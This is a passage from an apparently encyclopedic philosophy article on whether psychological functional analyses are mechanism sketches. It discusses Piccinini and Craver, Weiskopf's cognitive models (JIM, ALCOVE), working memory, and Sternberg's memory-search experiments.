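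Her second restriction limits it to non-contrastive explanations. We can answer the contrastive question of why Socrates died rather than lived by saying that his drink contained poison. But if we ask for an explanation of the event of his death, without any contrast, then everything that made a difference to it is relevant, including both the poison and whatever made his death happen as it did.

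A functional analysis can completely answer a contrastive question. In one memory experiment, people took as long to confirm that a number was on a list as to report that it was missing. Why didn't they answer faster when the number was there? The proposed explanation is that they checked the whole list either way. Rumana, who takes the example from Shapiro, can't see what information about the brain would add to this answer, so she concedes that the argument fails for contrastive explanations. But for a non-contrastive explanation of one person's response, both the checking and the parts of the brain that did it are relevant, and we have no reason to leave either out.

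These restrictions make the argument more plausible but change its subject. Piccinini and Craver were discussing capacities, which a person can exercise many times, and we can't learn how to explain a capacity from an argument about a single response. A mechanist could perhaps require an explanation to include everything that one person's capacity depends on at one time, but almost every explanation in neuroscience would be incomplete by this standard. Rumana admits that the standard is too demanding for scientists with limited resources, and uses it only to decide which explanations belong to the same kind. A functional analysis that is incomplete only in this sense is hardly defective. Rumana also thinks that the restricted argument fails if the task a person performs is independent of the mechanism that performs it.

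### Are functional analyses sketches, or should they be?

Bantegnie objects that Piccinini and Craver draw a conclusion about the explanations psychologists actually give from a reason that concerns the explanations they ought to give. The conclusion is that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, and the reason is that an analysis with no commitment to parts would fail to explain. This reason supports the claim that psychologists should commit to parts, but it doesn't show that they do. Bantegnie says that Piccinini and Craver's critics make the same mistake when they defend the power of functional analyses to explain. They have shown at most that psychologists are not obliged to describe mechanisms.

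Someone might try to repair the argument by adding that functional analyses explain, and that the best explanation of this is that they are sketches. Bantegnie replies that the conclusion covers all functional analyses, so the added premise must too, and some functional analyses obviously explain nothing. That leaves the weaker conclusion that *successful* functional analyses are sketches. Bantegnie regards this as a different thesis, but it would probably satisfy most mechanists, who have no reason to care about unsuccessful analyses.

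Bantegnie also proposes a new version of the thesis, that there are no functional analyses, only mechanism sketches. If a sketch had to contain some neural terms along with its gaps, many psychological models would not qualify, because they contain none. Bantegnie instead counts an explanation as a sketch if the people who give it intend its terms to refer to neural structures. He suggests that mechanists could support the new thesis by showing that psychologists have gradually replaced their functional terms with neural ones.

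Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, compares the history of research on the sodium channel with that of research on attention. Neurobiologists started with a rough diagram of the channel, proposed possible mechanisms for its gate, and went on to describe the parts in detail. Psychologists also proposed "filters", which for attention let some information through and hold back the rest. Donald Broadbent's filter model came first, then Anne Treisman's, and later Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider's. On Stinson's account, psychologists refined the kind of model they began with instead of filling in the parts. She concludes that these models only look like mechanism sketches.

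In a reply to a later paper by Stinson, Bantegnie says that such cases don't refute his version of the thesis, because psychologists can intend to refer to neural structures without using neural terms. This makes his proposed test rather one-sided, since a switch to neural terms would have supported the thesis, but psychologists' failure to switch doesn't count against it.

It is also doubtful that intentions matter here. In the blog post, Piccinini said that psychological explanations describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists describe. People can describe something without knowing what it is. If a witness reports a light moving across the sky, and the light was on an aeroplane, she has described part of an aeroplane whatever she had in mind. Similarly, a functional analysis could describe a mechanism even if its author never thought about the brain. Rumana's version of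 the argument works this way, since it sorts explanations by what they represent. Bantegnie sets aside such questions about reference because he is asking what psychologists are doing when they explain. That is a reasonable question, but answering it won't show whether their explanations have gaps.

### Can two explanations be of one kind without either being a sketch?

Barberis separates three claims that Piccinini and Craver make together: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are of the same kind, that functional analysis is a species of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory until someone adds the missing detail.

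Barberis accepts that functional and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind in one sense, because both use idealised models to explain. But this doesn't make one a species of the other. Explanations that bring an event under a law can use models too, and they seem to be independent of mechanistic explanations. So functional explanations could be of the same kind as mechanistic ones in this sense and still be autonomous. Barberis recognises that Piccinini and Craver mean more than that both use models, but he argues that their rejection of autonomy depends on the claim that functional explanation is a species of mechanistic explanation, which needs its own argument.

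He then argues that the second and third claims are incompatible, because a model can't maximize both precision and generality. Suppose a description *d* fits a set of models *M₁*. If we make the description more precise, it fits only a subset of them, *M₂*. The models in *M₂* apply to fewer possible systems than those in *M₁*, so this gain in precision reduces generality.

Barberis illustrates this with an example from Weiskopf. Horseshoe crabs have compound eyes made of many simple units, and activity in one unit can inhibit its neighbours. The vertebrate retina has several layers and many more types of cell, but its receptors also inhibit one another. This "lateral inhibition" helps explain why we see light or dark bands at the edge of a gradual change in brightness. A detailed model of the crab's eye would not apply to ours, but a model that includes only the inhibition applies to both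 and shows what they have in common.

Barberis argues that if mechanists value generality, they should accept that a functional analysis can be a good explanation even though it leaves out structure, so the third claim is false. If they don't, functional analysts and mechanists have different aims, and the second claim is false because functional analysis is not a kind of mechanistic explanation.

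The argument against the second claim is weaker. It assumes that explanations belong to the same kind only if the people who give them share the same aims. A mechanist who sorts explanations by what they represent, as Rumana does, can reject this. The proof about precision concerns *possible* systems, so if every existing eye fit the more precise description, the extra detail would not exclude any of them.

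The argument against the third claim is more troubling for Piccinini and Craver, because Craver values generality. Barberis quotes a 2009 paper in which Craver compares drawings of particular specimens of the hippocampus, textbook diagrams of its main circuit, and computational models that leave out nearly all of its structure. Craver says the abstract models reveal regularities we can't see in the precise ones, though he thinks precision matters more for surgery. If so, more structural detail does not always make a model better. A mechanist could still call an abstract model a "sketch", but the word would no longer imply that the model needed finishing.

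Piccinini's later book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020) makes the view part of a larger theory, in which cognition is computation by neural mechanisms with many equally real levels. If all levels are equally real, we can't rank functional analyses lower on the grounds that only the smallest parts are real. The theory doesn't settle whether a description of one level can be a complete explanation.

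### One question or two?

Roth and Cummins (2017) reply by returning to Cummins's distinction between analysing a capacity and saying how a system implements the analysis. If these answer different questions, a functional analysis can answer the first completely without answering the second.

Zamecnik's diagram of protein synthesis was a sketch because it left out the step that puts the amino acids in order. He wanted to know how cells make proteins, and he could not explain this without that step. A description of a child's method for multiplying 27 by 14 is not a sketch in this way. She multiplies 27 by 4 to get 108, multiplies 27 by 10 to get 270, and adds the two to get 378. A neuroscientist might later discover which cells hold the 108 in memory while she works out the 270. This would explain how she remembers a number, but it would not add a step to her method.

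Piccinini and Craver can reply that each step in the method is itself a capacity. To know why the child can multiply, we also need to know why she can remember the 108, and explaining that will eventually require describing her brain. Cummins accepts this too, so the two sides agree about what a complete *theory* would include, but disagree about whether the description of the child's method is already a complete *explanation* of something.

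Neuroscience could also show that the description is wrong, for example, if the child has memorised the answer to this sum and never does the steps. The analysis would then be false, which is a different fault from being a sketch.

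## Can a model explain if its parts match no parts of the system?

The child who multiplies 27 by 14 carries out every step herself, so we don't expect to find a separate part of her for each step. But many psychological models divide the mind into memory stores, filters and stages of processing, and a diagram of one can easily be mistaken for a diagram of parts. Weiskopf calls these "cognitive models" and says they explain psychological capacities in terms of representations and the processes that act on them. He argues that such a model can explain a capacity even if the components it describes match no parts of the brain. If he is right, a cognitive model need not be a mechanistic explanation, or even a sketch of one.

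### The real components requirement

Weiskopf's target is a requirement that he finds in Craver's work and names the "Real Components Constraint": the components in a model should be real components of the mechanism. According to Craver, a box-and-arrow diagram whose boxes and arrows correspond to no components or activities only redescribes the phenomenon or gives a how-possibly model. Weiskopf turns this into an argument against those of Cummins's analyses that mention no components:

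1. These analyses describe no components.
2. Without components, an explanation can only restate the phenomenon or guess at how the system might work.
3. Neither a restatement nor a guess explains anything.
4. Therefore these analyses do not explain.

Weiskopf rejects the second premise. Psychologists can test whether a capacity is made up of certain simpler ones without looking at the brain, as with the child's ability to divide, so an analysis need not remain a guess. They can also fill gaps in an analysis without mentioning any parts. For example, if it includes only the ability to rotate a mental image, they could add that people rotate the image two degrees at a time, or that they have to finish rotating it before they can shift it sideways.

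Craver also objects that if, as Cummins says, different analyses of the same capacity need not compete, perhaps none of them tells us how the system actually works. Weiskopf replies that Cummins was writing about analyses that give a system's states a meaning, for example by treating them as numbers. The same physical process might support more than one such reading. But Cummins does not accept every analysis that fits the behaviour. A grammar could correctly predict which sentences English speakers accept and still not explain their ability, if nothing in the speakers implements it.

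This answers the charge that any model would be acceptable, but it also supports Craver, because something about the speakers' internal structure has to determine which grammar they implement. Weiskopf allows that structural facts can help to decide this, but he denies that the explanation has to describe them.

### JIM, a model of object recognition

Cognitive models are closer to mechanistic explanations than Cummins's analyses are, because they have components and the arrows between them stand for causes. Weiskopf's main example is JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), a neural network that John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992 to model how people recognise objects. Someone who knows what a Boeing 747 looks like can recognise one from many angles and distances, even when part of it is hidden. JIM builds on Biederman's hypothesis that people break objects down into "geons", simple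 solid shapes such as blocks, cylinders and cones. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a curved tube on its side.

JIM has seven layers. The first contains a line drawing of the object's edges, seen from one viewpoint. The second extracts vertices, where edges meet, along with axes of symmetry and "blobs" (filled regions with rough outlines). *Dynamic Binding*, an earlier paper on the network, describes vertices and axes as viewpoint-invariant, which makes them useful for recognising an object from a new angle. The third layer uses these features to compute the attributes of each geon, including its size, its orientation and whether its axis is straight or curved. The fourth and fifth layers compute relations between geons, such as whether one is above or beside another. Each cell in the sixth layer represents one geon together with its relations to the rest. The seventh layer adds up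 the activity of the sixth over time and gives the network's best guess at what the object is.

Weiskopf reports that JIM's performance resembles that of people. Both recognise an object about as well when its picture is a different size, in a different place or mirror-reversed, and both do worse when the picture is rotated in its own plane. The model has an obvious gap, because finding axes of symmetry is a hard problem and Hummel and Biederman enter the axes by hand. Weiskopf accepts that this is a placeholder, but his argument relies on other ways a model can fail to match the brain.

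### Reification, functional abstraction and fictionalization

Weiskopf describes three techniques that produce such mismatches. One of them, reification, is positing a stable object where there is none. His example is Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's 1992 model of the working memory that people use to understand sentences. In this model, the system has a limited quantity of "activation", and the less it has, the less it can process at once.

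No single thing in the brain is this quantity. In a later paper, Just, Carpenter and a colleague wrote that it corresponds to a set of resources, including the action of neurotransmitters, the metabolic systems that support the cells, and the condition of the connections between them. Treating these as one quantity makes it easier to understand how readers differ and how brain injuries affect comprehension. Weiskopf thinks the symbols in traditional computer models of thought are also reifications. A program can copy, move and delete a symbol like a word on a page, but anything in the brain that might serve as a symbol is a process, such as a train of electrical spikes.

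Functional abstraction is grouping things by what they do, even where the groups cut across the system's physical organisation. JIM has separate networks for vertices, axes and blobs, but the visual cortex may not have a separate map for each. Weiskopf thinks this would count against JIM only if the model implied that such maps exist. He requires only that some stable pattern of organisation in the brain performs each layer's function and has the right effects on the others.

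He makes the same point about ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories by comparing them with remembered examples. ALCOVE has "attentional gates", which give a feature such as colour more influence when it matters for the task. A gate marks where in the process attention has its effect, but it need not correspond to any place in the brain.

Fictionalization is adding a component that the modellers know does not exist. Hummel and Biederman did this so that JIM could keep track of several geons at once. Suppose the picture shows a cone on top of a block. In the third layer, the cells for curved and straight cross-sections are active, as are the cells for two different positions, but nothing yet shows which cross-section goes with which position. JIM uses timing to group the cells. Those that describe the same geon fire together, at a different time from those that describe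 another geon.

Hummel and Biederman connected cells with "fast enabling links" to keep the right ones firing in step. These links are separate from the connections that carry ordinary activation. They assumed, knowing it was false, that signals cross the links infinitely fast, so that two cells can fire together however many links lie between them. Weiskopf adds that the brain certainly has no high-speed fibres used only to synchronise cells. But Hummel and Biederman compared the links with other ways of producing synchrony and argued for keeping them, so the links are not placeholders like the hand-entered axes.

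Mechanists can reply that a fiction explains only by standing for something real. Here the links stand for synchronous firing, which does seem to occur between distant regions of the brain. Weiskopf nearly grants this when he says that something in the brain does what the links do, although it isn't a link or any other single entity. Hummel and Biederman also wrote that infinite speed is a much stronger assumption than the task requires. So fast signals would be enough, and the impossible speed is a convenience with no explanatory role. JIM can recognize objects because its cells for the same geon fire together. Mechanists will count it as a gap that JIM gives no true account of how the brain achieves this synchrony.

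Reification is not much of a problem for mechanists either. "Activation" summarises many physical resources, much as a household's income summarises wages, rent and interest, so the term still refers to real things. Functional abstraction is Weiskopf's best case, because in such cases the model's divisions may conflict with the brain's.

### Is a spread-out mechanism still a mechanism?

In *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Povich argues that JIM, ALCOVE and a related model called SUSTAIN are mechanism sketches after all, and supports this with a method that combines such models with brain scans. Piccinini and Craver had already allowed that a component may be too spread out for anyone to describe its structure neatly. On their view, a layer of JIM can still describe a component even though it matches no single region of the cortex.

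Weiskopf answers that this stretches the idea of a mechanism too far. The heart pumps only because its valves and chambers are in the right places, and Craver himself gives spatial arrangement an important role in confirming mechanistic explanations. If parts can be spread across the brain, it is hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins. For example, the remembered examples in ALCOVE might take up large portions of the cortex, which also do many other things. If any pattern can count as a part, we learn nothing about how the brain works by calling it a mechanism.

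Weiskopf's later paper *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* develops the point about space. A diagram of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, shows the shape of the cell's ending and the width of the gap, but the length of an arrow in a diagram of working memory means nothing. Weiskopf borrows from Herbert Simon the idea that we can divide a system by how strongly its elements interact as well as by where they are. We understand what a central bank does in a financial system by looking at its effects on lending and interest rates, and its location hardly matters. Weiskopf takes this example from Kuorikoski, who still regards the financial system as a mechanism. So the example shows that we can understand a system without knowing where its components are, but it doesn't settle whether the system is a mechanism.

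The two sides debated this in the comments on Weiskopf's blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*. Piccinini wrote that mechanistic models leave out many things, including spatial relations, although leaving those out makes a model sketchier. Another commenter pointed out that Piccinini and Craver accept "any robustly detectable configuration of structural properties" as a possible component. Weiskopf also treats robustness, meaning that different methods detect the same thing, as a sign that a psychological component is real. The commenter wondered whether the disagreement was partly about words.

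The dispute seems to be partly about the word "mechanism", but there is also a disagreement about whether a model lacks something when it leaves out location. Weiskopf replied that calling such a model a sketch holds it to a standard of completeness it was never meant to meet. Another commenter objected that modellers cannot simply decide which facts are relevant. Two components can interact only if something connects them, so claims about function limit spatial arrangement, and nobody knows in advance which of those limits will matter. This is a good reason to use anatomy as evidence, but a weaker reason to think that the model itself must include anatomy. Weiskopf already accepts that evidence for a cognitive model can come from neuroscience. In the terms used here, he defends the model's autonomy in explanatory force and vocabulary but not in evidence.

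Weiskopf's later chapter also distinguishes two ways of improving a model. Researchers can add detail at the same level, for instance by working out what information a memory store contains and in what format. Or they can go down a level and explain how the store itself works. A biologist who has explained how certain signalling molecules reach the synapse might go on to ask how the cell makes them. That is a new question, and leaving it open did not make the original explanation incomplete. Weiskopf agrees that most current cognitive models are sketchy, but he sees no reason why psychologists could not fill the gaps with more psychology.

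### Finding psychological components by experiment

Piccinini and Craver argue that without a link to parts, nothing distinguishes a system's causal structure from an arbitrary division of its capacities. Weiskopf answers that psychologists can find causal structure by manipulating it. He applies Craver's own tests for a real part: it has stable properties, independent methods detect it, researchers can intervene on it, and it exists under normal conditions. He thinks ALCOVE's attentional gates pass. For example, researchers can detect the effect of attention both in how people categorise things and in how similar they judge them to be, and can change it by rewarding correct answers or distracting people.

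Weiskopf also points out that researchers can run models like ALCOVE on a computer, change their settings and even damage them to see what happens. This is less convincing because it shows control over the program rather than over a person.

The experiments on working memory in his later chapter are better evidence. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model includes a "phonological loop", which consists of a short-term store for speech sounds and a process of silent rehearsal that refreshes them. The rehearsal process also converts written words into sounds. Weiskopf describes experiments that affect the loop in different ways:

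- People find it harder to remember a list of similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, map, cab, can", than a list like "pit, day, cow, sup, pen". Similarity of meaning makes no difference to how easily they recall the words.
- Repeating a word aloud while trying to remember a list makes recall much worse. It also removes the effect of similar sounds when people read the words instead of hearing them. The model predicts this because the rehearsal process is no longer free to convert the written words into sounds.
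- Hearing speech in an unfamiliar language makes people worse at memorising digits that they see, compared with silence or white noise. Changing tones have a similar effect, which suggests that the store takes in certain patterns of sound automatically.

Weiskopf concludes that the loop is a "control variable", a term he takes from the philosopher John Campbell. Roughly, changing a control variable makes a large, specific and systematic difference to the outcome. These results are hard to explain if the loop is an arbitrary division of memory. But they would be the same whether the store was in one small patch of cortex or spread across half the brain. They support the claim that psychologists can discover causes without looking at the brain, but they don't show whether those causes match parts of the brain.

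Weiskopf also argues that causal explanation does not always require a mechanism. When a cell makes a protein, the chain of amino acids often folds into its final shape without help, because of its structure and ordinary physical forces. He sees no mechanism here. A mechanist could reply that the amino acids are parts that attract and repel one another, and that their order determines the result. This looks like a mechanism by the definitions mechanists now use, so the example adds little to Weiskopf's case.

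### When psychology and neuroscience draw different lines

Stinson also rejects the "seamless" integration that Piccinini and Craver propose, but she does not conclude that cognitive models are non-mechanistic. Her dissertation argues that information-processing models and mechanism sketches systematically include and leave out different information. She later argued that psychology and neuroscience can divide the same system into different parts, and that both divisions may be worth keeping.

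Memory is one of her test cases. Psychologists divide it into encoding, storage and retrieval, and into short-term and long-term memory. After surgery on his hippocampus, a patient known as H.M. could no longer form new lasting memories. Researchers then looked in the hippocampus for mechanisms of encoding, storage and retrieval, but mostly failed to find them. Recordings from rats instead revealed cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place, which suggested that the hippocampus processes spatial information. Many researchers now think it supports both navigation and memory for facts and events. Other studies have cast doubt on whether encoding and retrieval are distinct operations in the brain, and on whether short-term and long-term memory are separate systems.

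Piccinini and Craver say that this analysis will have to change if neuroscience forces us to merge or split the capacities it lists. Stinson observes that it hasn't changed. Psychologists still use the old divisions in textbooks and experiments, and clinicians use them to help patients remember advice from therapy. She thinks a poor fit with neuroscience gives psychologists a reason to look again at a cognitive model, but that they may weigh this reason against the model's successes.

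The continued use of the divisions is weak evidence that they are correct, since a false model can remain useful for a long time. The neural evidence against them is also less decisive than it looks. One set of cells could take part in both encoding and retrieval even if these are different processes, just as people enter and leave a shop by the same door. The case does show that researchers can be misled if they assume that each box in a model will have its own place in the brain.

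Stinson thinks cognitive models can still be mechanistic if we allow for what she calls generic mechanisms. A generic mechanism is the real counterpart of an abstract type, and every instance of the type shares its causal powers. Lateral inhibition, which occurs in both crabs' eyes and ours, is an example. On this view, the causes in a mechanism also don't have to be parts of it. Running raises a person's heart rate, for example, but running isn't a part of the person. So Stinson keeps mechanistic explanation, but she expects partial connections between many overlapping models rather than a single hierarchy of parts within parts for all mechanisms.

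### What would show that a mismatch is permanent?

A failure to find the neural counterpart of a component proves little, because researchers may have looked in the wrong place or at the wrong scale. Finding a difference between brain scans from two tasks does not show that they have located a component either, because scans from almost any two tasks will differ somewhere. Weiskopf cites a review suggesting that, for any two supposed cognitive functions, some pattern of brain damage will impair one and spare the other. If that is right, such a pattern cannot show that each function has its own part.

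To show that a mismatch is permanent, researchers would need strong evidence for both models. The cognitive model would have to keep predicting the results of new experiments, including experiments that manipulate its components one at a time. Otherwise the simplest conclusion is that the model is wrong. Neuroscientists would also need an account of the brain's mechanism that predicted the same results but contained no component with the role that the cognitive model describes. With that account, the mismatch could not be due to ignorance of how the brain produces the behaviour.

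A traffic jam shows how this could happen. Jams often move backwards along a motorway while the cars in them move forwards, so the cars that make up a jam keep changing. Even someone who knew the position and speed of every car could not identify the jam with a fixed set of cars. The jam would still be real, and the police could shorten it by lowering the speed limit further back.

Further research could show either that the phonological loop is a distributed component of the brain or that it matches no component. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity, spread over many regions, that carried the sounds a person was trying to remember. If they could recognise the same pattern with new words and new tasks, and disturbing it caused the same errors as irrelevant speech, they would have found a distributed component, and the earlier mismatch would have been a gap in their knowledge. But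 suppose the activity that preserved the sounds changed from task to task and had nothing in common except its effect on recall, and disturbing it always disrupted other abilities just as much. More recordings would then only confirm that the loop does not match the brain's own divisions.

A mechanist could insist that there is a component in the second case. Whenever an experimenter interferes with the loop, something in the brain changes, and the mechanist could count whatever changes as the component, however scattered it is. But then no evidence could reveal a mismatch, so the real components requirement would rule nothing out. For the requirement to rule anything out, mechanists have to add that neuroscientists could identify the component without relying on the cognitive model, for example from its connections or its response to stimulation. Weiskopf's claim then becomes a testable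 claim about the brain. JIM and the models of working memory don't establish it, because neuroscientists don't yet know enough about how the brain recognises objects or remembers words to say which components are missing.

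## Can behaviour alone show which functional analysis is true?

Behaviour can often show that a functional analysis is false, because different ways of doing a task usually take different amounts of time or lead to different mistakes. Showing that an analysis is true is harder, because another analysis may predict the same times and mistakes. Whether functional analysis has autonomy in evidence depends on how common such rival analyses are and whether further behavioural experiments can rule them out.

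### Two ways to multiply

Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in school, multiplying digit by digit and adding up the partial products. The other uses repeated addition. For 123 × 4, the first machine computes three single-digit products and the second does four additions. For 123 × 400, the first computes nine products, counting those with zeros, and the second does 400 additions. Both machines get 492 and 49,200, so we can tell which method each one uses from its running times but not from its answers.

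The adding machine takes about twice as long to compute 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*, which Cummins calls the "linearity effect". The school machine takes about the same time for both, because 24 and 12 each have two digits, and it slows down only when the multiplier has more digits.

For Cummins, the ability to multiply is a capacity, and the linearity effect is incidental, a result of the way one machine multiplies. Although nobody would construct a theory just to explain an incidental effect, such effects are valuable evidence when two models are "weakly equivalent", meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs by different methods. Cummins cites work by Paul Smolensky and colleagues on programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For any such program in a certain programming language, they showed how to construct a neural network that produces the same analyses.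 We therefore can't tell from the analyses alone whether we are dealing with the program or the network, but the two models predict very different incidental effects.

Cummins also describes a machine that could mislead us. It uses the school method, but it calculates how long repeated addition would have taken and waits that long before answering. Its delays are part of what it computes, so they are not incidental. Cummins thinks we might still discover the true method, perhaps by disabling the timer while the multiplier keeps working. Or the timing calculation might become too slow on very large numbers, so that the delays no longer matched those of repeated addition. If the system were a person, we could also test whether the delays changed with her beliefs about the task. They should not change if they were only a side effect of her method.

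### Barrett's defence of the received view

Barrett uses incidental effects to defend the received view against Piccinini and Craver. He grants that a functional analysis commits us to some parts or other that carry out the steps, just as each task on an assembly line happens somewhere on the line. But a mechanistic explanation has to describe the parts and how they interact, which a functional analysis doesn't have to do. If it were enough to assume that there are parts, Barrett says, everyone would be a mechanist and mechanism would no longer be an interesting view.

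Barrett takes Piccinini and Craver to think that we can't have adequate reason to accept a functional analysis without some support from neuroscience. Behaviour can easily provide a little support for an analysis, so their claim is presumably that behaviour alone can't provide enough for us to accept it. Barrett thinks research on working memory shows that it can.

In *Working Memory*, Baddeley (2011) characterises the phonological loop by several effects on recall, including the effect of similar sounds. In one of his early experiments, people got around 80% of five-word sequences right when the words sounded different, but only about 10% when they sounded alike. Similarity of meaning lowered the score only from about 75% to 65%. With ten-word lists, similarity of meaning mattered more than similarity of sound. We would expect this if people hold a short list in mind as sounds but rely more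 on meaning to learn a long one. Baddeley also lists a word length effect, in which people remember fewer long words than short ones. On the loop account, this happens because long words take longer to rehearse, so more of the list fades before the person gets back to it.

Behavioural results can also show where an analysis is wrong. For example, people who keep repeating "the" while they read a list of digits should hardly be able to use the loop, yet they still remember a fair number of the digits. Findings that didn't fit the model led Baddeley to add another component, the "episodic buffer". This favours Barrett, though the evidence on working memory is not purely behavioural, since psychologists have also used brain scans and studied patients with brain damage.

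Barrett defines explanatory autonomy as the ability to give genuine explanations without knowing anything about other sciences, even closely related ones. He distrusts Piccinini and Craver's definition, on which psychology is autonomous only if findings in neuroscience put no direct constraints on it. Suppose geologists discover that an island split from the mainland 20,000 years ago. Biologists' account of the island's species must then fit this date, but nobody concludes that evolutionary explanations lack autonomy from geology.

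The island example is a good reason not to conclude that an explanation lacks force just because it is constrained. But it also shows why autonomy in evidence is harder to defend. Biologists who never asked about the date might accept a false history of the island, and psychologists who never looked at the brain might make the same kind of mistake.

Barrett considers the objection that one method could use a hidden timer to mimic another's timing. Like Cummins, he replies that an experiment might disable the timer. He adds that we should prefer simpler analyses, so we have no reason to believe in a timer without any sign of one. This appeal to simplicity is a fair reply to the hidden timer objection, but it would not help against an equally simple rival analysis.

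### Sternberg's search through memory

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, used response times to study how people search their memory. In his first experiment, eight students saw lists of one to six digits, each digit shown for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, they saw a test digit. They pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it hadn't, then tried to recall the whole list. They pulled the wrong lever in only 1.3% of trials, so Sternberg could assume that they usually remembered the list correctly.

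Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. The straight line that Sternberg fitted to the average times rose from about 435 milliseconds for one digit to about 625 for six, and it accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment, six students learned a set of one, two or four digits and used it for 180 trials in a row, including practice. The slope was again about 38 milliseconds per digit, so practice with a set had not made the search faster.

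Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The remaining time, just under 400 milliseconds, is spent on steps that do not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever.

If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would make an average of (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons when the test digit was on a list of *s* digits, and *s* comparisons when it wasn't. With six digits, that is 3.5 comparisons against 6. Each extra digit would therefore add only half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". Sternberg made the same prediction in a longer 1969 article, which Cedrus quotes.

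Sternberg found almost no difference between the slopes. In the first experiment they differed by 9.6 milliseconds per digit, mainly because people were about 50 milliseconds faster to say "yes" than "no" when the list had only one digit. For lists of two to six digits, the difference was 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2. In the second experiment it was 1.6 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.0. He concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that people check the whole list even after finding a match.

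Sternberg suggests that searching the whole list may be quicker than stopping at a match. Finding out whether a match has occurred may take a long time, and if the search has to stop while this happens, it may be quicker to finish the list and find out once at the end. The search is about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves. The participants reported rehearsing the list silently, but Sternberg thinks this was probably a separate process that kept the list in memory.

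Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust?*, uses this experiment to argue against the mechanists, and Rumana takes her example of a contrastive explanation from him. She describes the response times as equal for digits that were and weren't on the list, but the argument only requires that both rise at the same rate as the list gets longer. If people took 50 milliseconds longer to say "no" whatever the length of the list, their response times would still fit an exhaustive search, because the extra time could come from preparing the response.

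Shapiro's example is a good one if people actually search the list exhaustively. If they don't, exhaustive search can't explain their response times, however well it predicts them.

### Parallel searches that look serial

Sternberg considered whether people might compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. If all the comparisons began and ended together, longer lists would take no more time. But if the comparisons varied in how long they took and the person waited for the slowest, longer lists would take longer on average, because the slowest of many comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of a few.

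However, independent comparisons could not easily produce such a steep and straight line. For example, if each comparison takes one unit of time on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution (in which an unfinished comparison is always equally likely to finish in the next moment), the slowest of *n* comparisons takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* units, so the second digit adds half a unit and the sixth adds only a sixth. Sternberg found that his averages departed significantly from a curve of roughly this shape. He also calculated an upper limit on how steeply the time could rise if parallel comparisons were independent, and his results exceeded it.

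In the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend showed that parallel models can match serial ones exactly if the comparisons are not independent. Suppose a person has a fixed capacity *v* and shares it equally among the unfinished comparisons. With *n* digits, each comparison runs at rate *v*/*n*. If the completion times are exponentially distributed, the rate at which any one of the comparisons finishes is *n* × *v*/*n* = *v*, so the first to finish takes 1/*v* on average. The person then shares the capacity among the remaining *n* − 1 comparisons, so the next one also takes 1/*v* on average, and the whole set takes *n*/*v*.

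A serial search also takes *n*/*v* if each comparison takes 1/*v* on average. If its comparison times are also exponential, the two models predict the same distribution of response times, not just the same average. Both also predict equal slopes if the person waits for every comparison to finish. Similarly, two cooks with six dishes to prepare can finish at the same time even if one completes each dish before starting the next and the other keeps switching between them.

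This is a more serious problem for Barrett than the machine with the hidden timer. The idea that people divide a limited capacity among the items on a list is no more complicated than the idea that they go through the list in order, and psychologists have other reasons to think that attention is limited. We can't reject the parallel model just because we prefer simple analyses.

Other models of the task involve no search of this kind. Nosofsky, Little and colleagues (2011) applied a model in which a test item seems more familiar the more it resembles the remembered items. Evidence for "old" or "new" builds up until the person has enough to respond. Nosofsky (2014) tested a familiarity model on lists of up to 16 items, where response times rose along a curve instead of a straight line. The model fit the results well, although its several adjustable parameters made a good fit easier to achieve.

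A curve for lists of 16 items doesn't refute a claim about lists of six digits. In 2016, Sternberg defended exhaustive search and argued that many apparent counterexamples came from experiments with different procedures. He acknowledged that some people seem to search more slowly and stop when they find a match. So even if most people search exhaustively, the average can't explain how long a particular person took. Sternberg also thought that later discoveries about the brain had made his theory more plausible, so he did not rely on behaviour alone.

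### Can a different process make up for a different representation?

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued more generally, in a debate over mental imagery, that behaviour can't settle how people represent things. People take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object if they would have to turn one drawing further to match the other. Some psychologists concluded that people rotate something like a picture in their minds. Others thought that people use sentence-like descriptions. Cummins also mentions the possibility that people estimate how long a real object would take to turn, in which case the delay would be part of what they compute.

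Anderson's point was that behaviour depends on a representation together with the process that acts on it, so we can change one and make up for it by changing the other. Suppose a theory has a process *T* that turns one picture into another, and a rule *f* that translates each picture into a description without losing any information. We can construct a rival process that works on descriptions:

*T*′ = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹

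Read from the right, *T*′ translates the description back into a picture, applies *T*, and translates the result into a description. It therefore produces a description of the picture that *T* would have produced. Similarly, a calculator that stores numbers in binary could convert them to decimal, multiply them using the school method and convert the answer back. It would give the same answers as a calculator that stored numbers in decimal.

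The formula guarantees the same answers but not the same running times, because translation takes time. To match the times as well, the rival theory needs a process that achieves the same result without the extra steps, and there may be no plausible one. The rival as constructed also still contains pictures, since it translates back into them before doing anything. Some theories may therefore have no credible rival, but Anderson's construction still shows that we can't infer a form of representation from behaviour without assuming something about the processes that use it. Anderson thought that without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists would not be able to establish whether people think in pictures or in descriptions.

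### Using brain scans to choose between models

In 2013 Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love used evidence from the brain to choose between two models of how people sort things into categories. In an exemplar model, such as ALCOVE, people compare a new object with individual examples they remember. In a prototype model, they compare it with a kind of average of each category. Someone deciding whether an animal is a dog might compare it with dogs she has met, or with her idea of a typical dog.

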